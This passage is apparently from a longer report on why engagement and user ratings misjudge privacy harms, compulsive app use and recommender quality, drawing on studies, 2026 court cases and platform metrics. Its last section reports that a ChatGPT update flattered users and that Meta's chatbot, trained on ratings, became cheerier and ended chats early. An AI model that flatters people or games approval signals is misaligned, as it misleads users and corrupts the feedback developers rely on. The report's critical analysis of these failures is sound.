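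Hoadley, Xu and colleagues (2010), in *Privacy as information access and illusory control*, surveyed 172 Facebook users at a large US university a month after News Feed launched. Looking back, 68% described their first reaction as negative and 9% as positive. Asked how they now felt about the information in the feed, 49% were uncomfortable and 23% comfortable. The two questions were worded differently and the first relied on memory, so comparing the answers gives only a rough measure of change. None of the users had closed their account because of the feed, but 49% had changed their privacy settings and 56% were less willing to reveal things about themselves online.

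Users may have learned that the feature was harmless, or their first reaction may have been correct about the loss of control. Facebook insisted that the feature revealed nothing new, and Hoadley and colleagues call the loss "illusory" because the same people could see the same information as before. But two-thirds of their respondents recognized that the information had already been available and had become easier to get. Easier access can matter a great deal, since a friend who would never have checked a profile now learns of a breakup without looking for it. In *Facebook's Privacy Trainwreck*, boyd (2008) argues that the sense of exposure disturbed people, even though anyone willing to make the effort could already have found the data.

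Users may have stopped protesting because they became used to the loss, which would be a reason to distrust their later approval. They were also judging a different product. Hoadley and colleagues think Facebook would have avoided much of the outcry if it had launched the feed with the controls it later added in response to complaints. The Carnegie Mellon users continued to hide their profiles over the following years, so some people may have accepted the feed by giving it less to show. And as Facebook grew, more and more of its users had never known the site without the feed, so their acceptance does not show that any protester changed their mind.

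The protesters seem to have been right that the original feed took away some of their privacy, but their anger did not reliably predict whether they would want the feature once they could control it. Facebook would have removed something many people came to value if it had treated the first week's reaction as final, but if it had waited two years to listen, it would have missed the objection that led to the improvement. Early disapproval can mislead as well as early approval, and in this case the reasons people gave were more useful than the number who complained.

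News Feed showed people nothing they couldn't already see, yet hundreds of thousands protested within days. Kogan's app passed the data of tens of millions of people to Cambridge Analytica, a political firm, and most of them didn't know for years. The strength of the immediate reaction depended much more on how visible the exposure was than on how far the data travelled.

### Why privacy harms are hard to rate

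Most disclosures cause no harm, so most users who rate those conversations highly will never have a reason to change their minds. Suppose 10,000 users each have one conversation that benefits them by 1 unit, but a leak harms one of them by 20,000 units. The average effect is a loss of 1 unit per conversation, yet a year later 9,999 of the users could still truthfully say they were better off. Asking users later does not correct the signal if developers count how many are satisfied and ignore how much the others were harmed.

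Details that are harmless separately may also cause harm in combination. Stutzman and colleagues note that a hometown and a birth date together can predict an American's Social Security number with reasonable accuracy. In 2005, most of the students they followed showed both. A chatbot can draw such inferences from an ordinary request. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), one participant realised that asking Microsoft's Copilot for halal restaurants would reveal their religion, but only after an interviewer brought up privacy.

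The person who rates a response is often not the person at risk. *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026) gives the example of medical staff who paste a patient's details into ChatGPT to write a report faster. The staff get a good report and may rate it highly, while the patient doesn't know the conversation took place. Even a later rating from the staff would not reflect the harm unless the patient found out and complained.

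People harmed by a loss of privacy can seldom trace the harm to its source. Someone who receives a convincing scam message can't tell whether the details came from a chatbot, a shop or a friend's phone. They may be angry about the scam for years and still rate the chatbot highly. In this respect, privacy is harder to rate than sleep, because a teenager can at least compare nights with and without the phone.

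### What people tell chatbots, and what they know

People now tell chatbots things they never put on a Facebook profile. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) analysed 179,057 ChatGPT conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It used an AI model to classify them and found personal health information in 21%. About 4% posed a high or extreme privacy risk, for example because the user had mentioned a stigmatised condition or a precise location.

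Many users do not know where this information goes. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 US adults in June 2026 found that 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from people such as close friends, parents or doctors. Among all respondents, 53% did not know or were not sure that most chatbots train on conversations by default, and only 25% knew that a court or the police could demand the records. When asked about companies using their conversations for training, 58% were uncomfortable with it. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and offers a rival chat service, so it has an interest in such results. But the share who were unaware or unsure about training is close to the 54% that Grosse and Ebert found among British users two years earlier.

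ChatGPT's memory feature can also save details about a user for later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 saved memories from 80 users and found that users had explicitly asked for only 4% of them. Zaman and Hoque found a share under 5%. Both teams searched for phrases such as "remember this", so they may have missed less direct requests. OpenAI's documentation states that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked, and users can review and delete them. It also states that the system should not save sensitive information on its own initiative, but Dash and colleagues found health information in the memories of 35% of participants.

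A user who asks about a symptom can rate the helpful reply they see, but that rating doesn't cover the lasting record of the symptom, which may be what matters later. Developers could get a better judgement without waiting years by showing the user what the system had saved or inferred and asking about that too. An interviewer's question similarly led one Copilot user to think about what a restaurant search revealed. This would not reveal a future leak or capture the views of a patient whose doctor pasted in their records, but it would let people judge a disclosure they currently cannot see.

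## Addictive design, where people use more than they endorse

People can see how long they have spent on an app, whereas they seldom see a loss of privacy happen. Someone still scrolling at one in the morning knows it is late and may already wish they had stopped. Courts and regulators were much slower to respond. A jury did not hold Meta and YouTube liable for hooking young users until March 2026, long after the designs at issue had become standard.

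### What the features change

A web page used to end, and the reader had to click to get another. Infinite scroll loads new posts before the reader reaches the bottom, which removes a natural moment to decide whether to go on. Watching another video once took a click, but autoplay starts the next one unless the viewer stops it. Notifications prompt people to open the app at a moment they did not choose.

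Variable rewards are rewards that arrive unpredictably. Most posts in a feed are dull and a few are delightful, and the user cannot tell which kind comes next. Ten dull posts in a row don't give the user a reason to stop, because the next one may be good. Slot machines keep people playing in much the same way.

*Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) describes two common explanations of compulsive use. In one, people learn to expect rewards that are nearly endless and take almost no effort to get. In the other, notifications and app icons become cues that people respond to out of habit. Both can be true, and neither implies that the features are always harmful. Autoplay suits someone who wants an hour of music while cooking, and a notification may bring a message from a friend.

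### Present bias

Present bias is the tendency to give the present extra weight over everything that comes later. The economist David Laibson published an influential model of it in 1997. Suppose an evening on an app brings 10 units of pleasure now and 15 units of harm later, in tiredness and unfinished work. A user who gives everything in the future half its weight counts that harm as 7.5, so the evening seems worthwhile.

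At the moment of choice: 10 − 0.5 × 15 = 2.5

The day before: 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 15 = −2.5

A user opens an app in the evening that they would have decided against opening a day earlier, though they have learned nothing new since. The day before, the pleasure and the harm were both in the future, so the user discounted them equally. By the evening the pleasure is immediate, and the user discounts only the harm.

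If a session gives 10 units of pleasure, this user would approve it in advance if its later harm were below 10, and would refuse it even at the moment of choice if the harm were above 20. Between 10 and 20, they start sessions they would have turned down the day before. Someone who failed to foresee half the harm would make the same choices, but could correct them after learning how large the harm is. Present-biased users need a way to decide earlier instead, because they already know this.

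Researchers can test whether people use an app more than they endorse by offering them a limit on their future use and seeing whether they take it. People who understand their own present bias have a reason to accept the limit, whereas people who simply enjoy the app have none.

### An experiment with self-imposed limits

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) studied about 2,000 American adults with Android phones, all of whom installed an app that recorded their screen time. The study concentrated on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants found especially tempting. A randomly chosen group could also set a daily time limit for each app, and in most cases they could not override a limit once they reached it. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, so people made them before experiencing either the pleasure or the downsides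 of the use they were limiting.

Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 78% set ones that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks. Use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to have the limits for three weeks. These results are hard to explain if time spent on an app reflects only how much people want to use it.

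The researchers also tested whether use is habit-forming. They offered another randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted. It was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the comparison group during the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower during the next three. Since people were no longer being paid to cut back, using the apps less seems to have weakened their desire to use them.

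Habit makes a lapse in self-control more harmful, because an extra hour today increases the temptation tomorrow. When Allcott and colleagues included habit in their model, they estimated that eliminating self-control problems would reduce use by 48 minutes a day, or 31%, which is the figure people usually quote. The experiment measured the 22-minute reduction directly, while the 48-minute estimate also depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds to price.

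Other reasons for caution are that the study began early in the coronavirus pandemic and recruited people through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Its surveys also helped participants set limits that matched their ideal screen time, and the researchers expect that a limit feature without this help would have had less effect. However, the estimate rose when they reweighted the sample to better match the US population. In a policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) still put the share at about one-third and recommend measures that help people act on their long-run preferences.

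If they are right, about two-thirds of the time people spend on these apps is not caused by poor self-control, so a company that treats time spent as approval would be right more often than wrong. But this average may overstate how reliable time spent is as a signal. A company that changes its design learns from the minutes the change adds, and those are probably more likely to be unwanted than the minutes people would have spent anyway.

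Participants also predicted their future app use fairly accurately. Those in the comparison group underestimated it by only about 4%. Many of the people offered limits wanted to use the apps less.

### Why engagement cannot tell enjoyment from lack of self-control

The company does not see what the user would have preferred. Kleinberg and colleagues model a user controlled jointly by an impulsive self and a forward-looking self. In their model, the platform wants users to be happy but can observe only how long they stay.

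Each session has two phases. In the first, the user's forward-looking self wants more. After each item it still wants more with probability q, so it wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. Each item is worth v to it and takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere. In the second phase, the forward-looking self has had enough, but with probability m the current item appeals to the impulsive self, which moves straight on to the next one. This adds m/(1 − m) items on average, each wasting time worth W.

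Items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + m/(1 − m)

Net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − mW/(1 − m)

The paper calls the probability m "moreishness", after the British word for food that is hard to stop eating, and writes it as p. In the invented figures below, v is 1.5 and W is 1.

| Content | m | Items wanted | Items viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Better | 0 | 14 | 14 | 7 |
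| More moreish | 0.80 | 10 | 14 | 1 |
| As moreish as the user will accept | 0.83 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| More moreish still | 0.90 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Better content and more moreish content both lengthen the session from 10 items to 14, but better content raises the user's net value from 5 to 7, while more moreish content lowers it to 1. A platform that measures only session length would rate the two changes as equally successful.

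In the last row, a visit would leave the user worse off, so the forward-looking self decides not to open the app. The company would see sessions get steadily longer until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only moreishness changes, the version with the highest engagement is worth nothing to the user. They compare this sudden departure to going "cold turkey", and note that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

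Moreish content is not always bad for people. A funny video can appeal to both selves, and if more moreish items are also more valuable, increasing moreishness can help the user up to a point. The company needs information besides session length to know which kind of content it has.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to tell whether people use a platform more than they endorse. If sessions get longer but fewer people choose to visit, the content is probably moreish. It is also probably moreish if many users leave as soon as the app suggests a break, because a break gives them a chance to act on their longer-term preferences. Turning off autoplay in principle gives them the same chance, but previews on the screen can draw them back in. If a user sees ten previews and each has an independent 10% chance of triggering an impulsive click, there is about a 65% chance that at least one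 will.

Another option is to ask people how long they wanted to stay and compare the answer with how long they stayed. In the table, this would distinguish the user who wanted 14 items from the one who wanted 10.

### Regret and the gap between intended and actual use

In a study published in June 2026, Ahmed and colleagues followed 21 people, most of them undergraduates, for seven days. When participants left a social media app, another app on their phones prompted them to rate their regret from 1 to 7 and to say whether they had spent less or more time than they intended. The researchers analysed 1,445 sessions.

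Regret was about twice as strongly associated with the gap between intended and actual use (coefficient 0.76) as with the length of the session (0.36). When the researchers put both into the same model, the coefficient for the gap barely changed, at 0.72, while the one for length halved to 0.18. Much of the apparent effect of long sessions therefore came from people using them for longer than they had intended. Regret was also higher at night, even after controlling for length, which fits the idea that people judge a session by what it displaced, in this case sleep.

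Only about 20% of the variation in regret came from stable differences between people. The rest came from differences between sessions, so dividing these users into addicts and everyone else would be misleading. The same person could be content with one session and regret another a few hours later.

The main weakness is that participants reported their intentions afterwards, alongside their regret. Someone who felt bad about a session may have concluded that they never meant it to last so long. A stronger test would ask people for their plans when they opened the app. The sample was also small and young.

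Some participants described losing track of time, so people don't always notice when they are overrunning. But these participants knew within minutes of stopping, and the researchers excluded ratings given more than an hour after a session. An immediate rating can therefore work well for this kind of harm if users are asked the right question. A chatbot developer could ask users whether a conversation went on longer than they intended. The developer could not learn this from the length of the conversation or from users coming back the next day. Whether companies can use such answers to rank content is a separate problem, which developers of recommender systems have faced for years.

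### Verdicts and a settlement in the United States

Politicians noticed these features well before the courts acted. Allcott and colleagues mention a 2019 bill by the US senator Josh Hawley that would have banned infinite scroll and autoplay and limited social media use to 30 minutes a day by default. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, traces the states' case against Meta to an investigation that followed newspaper reports in 2021. The states sued in 2023. New Santa Ana (2024) summarises their allegations, including that Meta sent alerts to draw young users back during school and at night.

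The first trials ended in March 2026. On 24 March, a New Mexico jury found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety, and set a penalty of $375 million. The next day, a Los Angeles jury returned a verdict against Meta and YouTube, as Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. The jury found that both companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment.

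Neither case is over. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the Los Angeles judge refused a new trial in early June, and Meta filed notice of appeal in July. YouTube filed its own notice six days later. Meta also plans to appeal in New Mexico.

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers in Los Angeles blamed infinite scroll and autoplay instead of particular videos. In April the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that Section 230 does not automatically protect companies from claims about how they design their products.

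The states' trial against Meta opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August and ended eight days later in a settlement of up to $17.1 billion with more than 50 attorneys general. A federal judge approved the deal with the 29 states in her case the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, and because the case settled, no jury decided whether the states were right. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that about $5 billion depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar obligations. Claims by individuals and school districts continue.

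Meta's settlement terms apply to users under 18. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., both of which only a parent can lift. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta* (2026) also lists prompts to turn off autoplay and personalised feeds, and pauses after 15 minutes of continuous use and after 60 and 90 minutes of total use. Massachusetts will also receive money for its claims over Cambridge Analytica, 12 years after Kogan's app collected the data.

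The research gives mixed support to these measures. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, adults chose their own limits, while here the settlement sets the limit and a parent decides whether to lift it. A fixed two-hour limit applies equally to planned and unplanned time, although regret depended more on the gap between them. The pauses give the user a chance to decide, which is closer to what Kleinberg and colleagues recommend. But three-quarters of the sessions Ahmed and colleagues recorded lasted about five minutes or less, too short for a pause at 15 minutes to appear. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement does not change infinite scroll.

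### European action

The European Commission is acting against infinite scroll under the Digital Services Act, a law that makes large platforms assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February 2026 it issued a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken this law. The Commission concluded that a constant supply of new content could put users into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). This mode resembles the impulsive self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. The maximum fine is 6% of global turnover. On 6 November the EU told TikTok to change its For You feed (Euronews, 2026, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*).

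A similar preliminary finding against Meta followed on 10 July. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) says Meta did not adequately assess the risks of infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The finding carries no penalty in itself, and Meta can respond before the Commission decides. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) reports that the Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks and make its recommendations depend less on engagement. The article argues that the legal basis for these demands is open to challenge.

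If these features were off by default, users could still turn them back on. Someone who enjoys autoplay would lose a few seconds, while someone who watches longer than they meant to would regain a moment to stop. How many people turned the features back on, and whether they later regretted it, would also be useful evidence about what users want.

### The companies' defence

After the Los Angeles verdict, ABC News reported, Meta called teenagers' mental health "profoundly complex" and denied that any one app could be blamed for it. At the August trial, according to Law360's *'Profits Won'*, Meta defended its safety practices as the best in the industry, while the states' lawyer told the jury that the company had hidden what it knew about the harm. If the states are right, Meta recognised the problem long before it acted, but the settlement left that undecided. TikTok called the Commission's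 preliminary findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them.

Meta has a point about mental health, since the evidence of harm to adolescents is strongest for heavy users. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, people paid to cut back reported better concentration but no significant change in happiness, anxiety or depression. A verdict about one woman cannot establish how many others were similarly harmed, and a company may settle a lawsuit for many reasons besides guilt.

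But people can spend more time on an app than they want without becoming ill, and Meta's argument does not address this. The evidence for such overuse comes from adults who chose to restrict their use and does not depend on any claim about depression.

YouTube argued at trial that it is a video platform, not social media (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). The distinction may matter in law, but autoplay removes the decision to play the next video on either kind of service. YouTube had the highest average regret of the apps in Ahmed and colleagues' study, at 3.8 out of 7, slightly above TikTok.

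## How recommender systems tried to count more than clicks

People can often tell within minutes that they watched for too long, but a video site can ask about only a small fraction of the videos it shows. Developers of recommender systems have worked on this problem for more than a decade. They started with clicks, moved to watch time, added satisfaction surveys, and finally tried to predict whether people would come back.

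To rank a feed, a system predicts how likely a user is to click on each item, comment on it, watch it to the end and so on. It multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarise a workshop with people from seven large platforms and note that hundreds of further terms often adjust this sum. Each attempt to repair the signal changed the terms in the sum or their weights.

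### From clicks to watch time

Viewers click before they have seen a video, so a click shows only that the title and picture appealed to them. YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan who searches for Wimbledon highlights and has to click through several videos of people talking about the match before finding any tennis. Each of those clicks counted in favour of a video the fan didn't want. In 2012 the company added watch time as a signal, and views immediately fell by 20%. YouTube kept the change and, according to Cunningham and colleagues, reported that retention rose in the long run. Retention measures how often people choose to use a platform, for example by counting daily users or visits.

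Watch time was also a flawed measure. Cristos Goodrow, who worked on the recommendations, wrote that he sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) warn that switching from clicks to time spent may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

The switch also showed that an improvement can look like a failure at first. Platforms usually test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. Cunningham and colleagues collected several cases in which the early result was the opposite of the later one.

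| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube adds watch time to clicks | Fewer clicks | Higher retention |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in a comparison group after three months |
| Facebook removes some quality checks for a random group of users | About 0.4% more posts viewed after one month | Lower activity after two years |

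Anyone who relied on a two-week test would probably have rejected both of YouTube's changes and dropped Facebook's quality checks. Perhaps people click on junk for a while before they learn that the feed is not worth opening. Both columns measure use, so the table shows that early use is a poor guide to later use, but not whether later use is a good guide to people's interests.

### Turning a few answers into a score for every video

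YouTube next tried surveying its users. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed its algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction". In 2017, Arab News reported that YouTube was surveying nearly 10% of its users. One version of the survey asked people to rate a video from the past week on a five-point scale from "one of the best" to "one of the worst". A later version asked viewers to give a video one to five stars, and YouTube counted the time they spent watching it as "valued watchtime" only if they gave it four or five.

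Most people never answer a survey about most videos, so Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, trains a model to predict what they would have said. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Meta shows a one-question survey after randomly chosen videos, including ones the user skipped, and gives more weight to answers from kinds of people who seldom respond. It then counts the top two of the five possible answers as a yes and the bottom two as a no, and discards the middle one.

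A logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, learns to predict these answers from a list of numbers x about the user and the video. These include the video's topic, the user's past behaviour and the main system's predictions of whether the user will engage with it. The model has a learned weight for each number, written together as w, and a constant b:

Predicted chance of a yes: p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

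It can calculate p for any user and any video, including the vast majority that no survey covers. The ranking system then adjusts the video's score:

If p is above 0.76: new score = old score + α

If p is below 0.38: new score = old score − β(0.38 − p)

Between the two thresholds the score stays the same. The company chooses α and β. With invented values of 0.05 for α and 0.5 for β, a video with a p of 0.80 gains 0.05 and one with a p of 0.18 loses 0.10.

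This model does much the same job as the reward model in RLHF, and its predictions can be quite poor. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explain about 4% of the variation. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a better model. Users said that 63% of the videos it picked out as matching their interests did match them, compared with 48% under the company's earlier rule.

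Weak predictions can still help when a system makes billions of choices. In a test with over 10 million users, Meta's model raised the number of high survey ratings by 5.4% and cut low ones by 6.8%. But the model's inputs are mostly engagement predictions. If an evening someone enjoyed and one they regretted produce the same inputs, the model will score them the same, no matter how honestly people answered the survey.

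### What the surveys ask

YouTube asked users about videos they had watched in the past week, so they could be judging a video several days after watching it. Meta asks its questions right after the video, so the answers are immediate ratings, though more deliberate than clicks.

The wording of survey questions and answers also matters. Several workshop participants said it was hard to get people to choose anything but a four or a five on a five-point scale, since "worth your time" is an easy standard to meet. YouTube once offered the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding", which gives people more ways to distinguish between videos they like.

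Viewers can also be satisfied with a video because they believe something false. YouTube executives acknowledged to Arab News that if someone rated a video claiming the moon landing was faked among the best of their week, the system would recommend it more widely. From 2019, the company used trained evaluators' assessments to demote such "borderline" videos, even when viewers were satisfied with them. It reports that Americans then spent 70% less time watching borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. Asking viewers again later would not have replaced the evaluators, because a viewer who still believes the video will still be satisfied with it.

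### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour interaction between friends and family over passive viewing, which research had linked to lower well-being. He expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) used internal documents to show that the company was also responding to a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017. Staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook.

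Facebook measured "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) with a points system. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment or a reshare with text earned 30. These points were then multiplied by factors that depended on how the people were connected. A hostile comment could earn as many points as a friendly one. The publisher BuzzFeed complained about the success of one of its own posts, a list of things white people are "guilty of saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. If all the comments had counted as significant, they would have earned as many points as 480,000 likes, before multipliers.

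Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts towards outrage because it spread. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. Staff also found benefits, since users considered posts from people close to them more meaningful, but concluded that the harm from the weight on comments and reshares was greater. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while the number of daily users mostly rose in tests.

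The evidence on users' opinions is mixed. Facebook surveyed people repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many said their feeds had got worse. But in a test that year, users with the new ranking were 0.5% more likely to report the highest level of satisfaction than users without it. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between people with the new ranking and a group that had gone six months without it.

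These results may be compatible. If political parties post angrier material because of the new ranking, that material also reaches users who still have the old ranking. Comparing the two groups would then miss part of the harm, because both are exposed to it. Cunningham and colleagues similarly warn that experiments on individual users do not capture how publishers respond to ranking.

In spring 2020, Facebook stopped boosting posts about politics and health based on how many comments and reshares they were likely to attract further down a chain of sharing. Early tests had shown that this reduced false content. According to a staff memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the change more widely but would not launch it if there was a "material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions (MSI), a metric the company had introduced two years earlier as a proxy for well-being. Lars Backstrom, a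 Facebook vice president, replied that people will exploit any optimisation and that a dedicated team worked to limit this.

### Posts that users called bad for the world

Facebook faced a similar choice later in 2020. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that the company asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Users were more likely to call a post bad if it had reached many people. Staff trained a model to predict these answers and used it to demote posts that users would probably call bad.

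The first version made objectionable posts less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. An internal summary called the results "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts, but less strongly. This left more objectionable material in people's feeds but did not reduce visits or time spent, and the company approved this version. A spokesman said Facebook never changes the feed "solely" because of the effect on time spent.

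Fewer visits may not have meant that users were worse off. Some may have wanted to see posts they disapproved of, and so had less reason to open the app when the feed showed fewer of them. Others may have found the feed duller. The drop might also have reversed after a few months, as a similar drop did when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos. People got one version or the other based on the number of visits, even though that number cannot be used to tell these cases apart.

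### A feed ranked by what users say they want

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared what Twitter's algorithm chose with what users said they wanted (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). They recruited 806 Americans and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown that person, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which set each came from. The table gives the difference between the first set and the second, in standard deviations.

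| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the tweet's author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Their own view of their political opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Engagement was a slightly useful guide to what people wanted overall, but a misleading one for politics. Twitter's own tests had shown that its ranking kept people on the site longer. Users kept on a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer tweets a day.

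The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and partisan than the engagement feed, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. People may sincerely want a one-sided feed, so asking them what they want does not remove every harm that ranking by engagement produces.

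Nobody used this third feed, which the researchers assembled afterwards from about 20 tweets per person. Twitter had already selected half of those tweets for engagement, and people rated the tweets immediately. The study can't show whether people would have been happier with such a feed after a month or would have kept opening it. The problem it identified persisted after Twitter became X. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feeds of 715 American users with the values those users said they held, and traced the mismatch to what people engage with.

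### Why retention became the measure of long-term value

Companies still needed a way to decide which signals to trust, and most chose retention. They can measure it for every user without surveying them, clickbait does not raise it for long, and their advertising revenue depends on it. It also responds to changes in ranking more clearly than the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues report that even large ranking changes usually shift measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months, too little for most experiments to detect. They add that such results do not prove platforms have no effect on well-being.

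Bakhshi and colleagues judged three survey questions by how well the answers helped a model predict whether people would return to the platform the next day. The questions asked whether a video was worth the user's time, whether it matched their interests, and how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. The model was 78% accurate without survey answers. Adding answers to the question about returning raised its accuracy to 83%, while the other two questions made no significant difference, so the researchers preferred the question about returning.

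But that question asks people to predict their behaviour, not to say whether they approve of it. Someone who expects to scroll again tomorrow but wishes they wouldn't should answer "very likely". In Allcott and colleagues' experiment on self-imposed limits, people predicted their own use accurately, and many still wanted to reduce it. A next-day visit is also a short-term outcome for a measure of long-term value, and the live test lasted only 14 days. In that test, visits per user rose by about 0.03% and "not interested" responses fell by about 2.6%, so the new ranking seems to have removed some content people disliked.

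Executives defend retention by arguing that dissatisfied users leave. At the Los Angeles trial in February 2026, Zuckerberg asked why people who were not having a good experience would "keep using the product", according to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026). He also testified that the company had replaced time-spent goals with a focus on usefulness, on the assumption that people use valuable things more, Education Week (2026) reported. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told the same court that profiting at users' expense is not good for the company in the long run, according to Fortune (2026). An employee had already made the same point in an internal Facebook training video from the time of the MSI change.

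Whether users keep coming back gives some information about how well a site serves them. Facebook users who saw more clickbait became less active within two years. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of self-control, return visits are also more informative than session length, but they show only that visiting seems better to the user than staying away, not how much better.

Real users may also open an app out of habit or because a notification prompts them, and many students stayed on TikTok because their classmates did. At the trial, the plaintiff's lawyer produced a 2020 Meta document showing that 11-year-olds were four times as likely as older users to keep coming back to Facebook. Few people would take this as evidence that Facebook was better for them. Departures reveal a harm only if people notice it, connect it with the product and can leave. Retention is least reliable where one of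 these conditions fails, as it does for most of the privacy harms and much compulsive use.

Denton and colleagues conclude that retention-based measures often fail to address addiction and weakened relationships, and can make them worse. Some chatbot developers have nevertheless used retention to choose what to reward.

### The regret test and a summary of the past month

Nir Eyal, who writes about the design of habit-forming products, proposes a "regret test". In Behavioral Scientist, he says designers should ask whether users would still do what the product encourages "if people knew everything the product designer knows". In Big Think's *Use the Regret Test to Promote Ethical Behavioral Design*, he suggests putting the question to a representative sample of users. Like the executives, he thinks people abandon products they regret using, so he sees the test as both ethical and good for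 business.

The test comes close to measuring a considered preference, and it would have suited the Cambridge Analytica case, where the app's designers knew what they were collecting but the users did not. It works less well when the designers don't know about the harm either. Facebook's staff did not foresee in January 2018 that political parties would become more negative, so they could not have told anyone. A company also has a reason to describe its own product favorably, so there is a case for having outsiders write the description.

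Stray and colleagues suggest that a platform show users a summary of what it had recommended over the past month and how they had used it, ask them to spend some time reflecting, and then ask how happy they were with it or how well it matched their goals. Someone who thinks one video at midnight is harmless might think differently after seeing a list of 20 late nights. Surveys about individual videos could not reveal that pattern, and few people could reconstruct it from memory.

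A monthly rating is hard to use because someone who watches 100 videos a day would be rating about 3,000 at once, with little indication of which ones affected the score. A company could instead show two large groups different rankings and compare their monthly ratings. But the platforms at the workshop had found that general satisfaction rarely changes enough to measure, and that narrower questions worked better, such as whether teenagers had received unwanted messages from strangers. A monthly review might therefore be more useful if it asked people something specific, such as how many of their late nights they had intended.

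## Thumbs-up as a reward in ChatGPT and Meta AI

Recommender systems had relied on clicks and likes for years before chatbot companies began training on one-click ratings from their own users. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Meta, which makes Meta AI, have both described the results. OpenAI withdrew an update within days because it flattered people. Meta's model became more cheerful and, when training gave the ratings the most weight, started saying goodbye before users had finished talking.

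### The April 2025 update to ChatGPT

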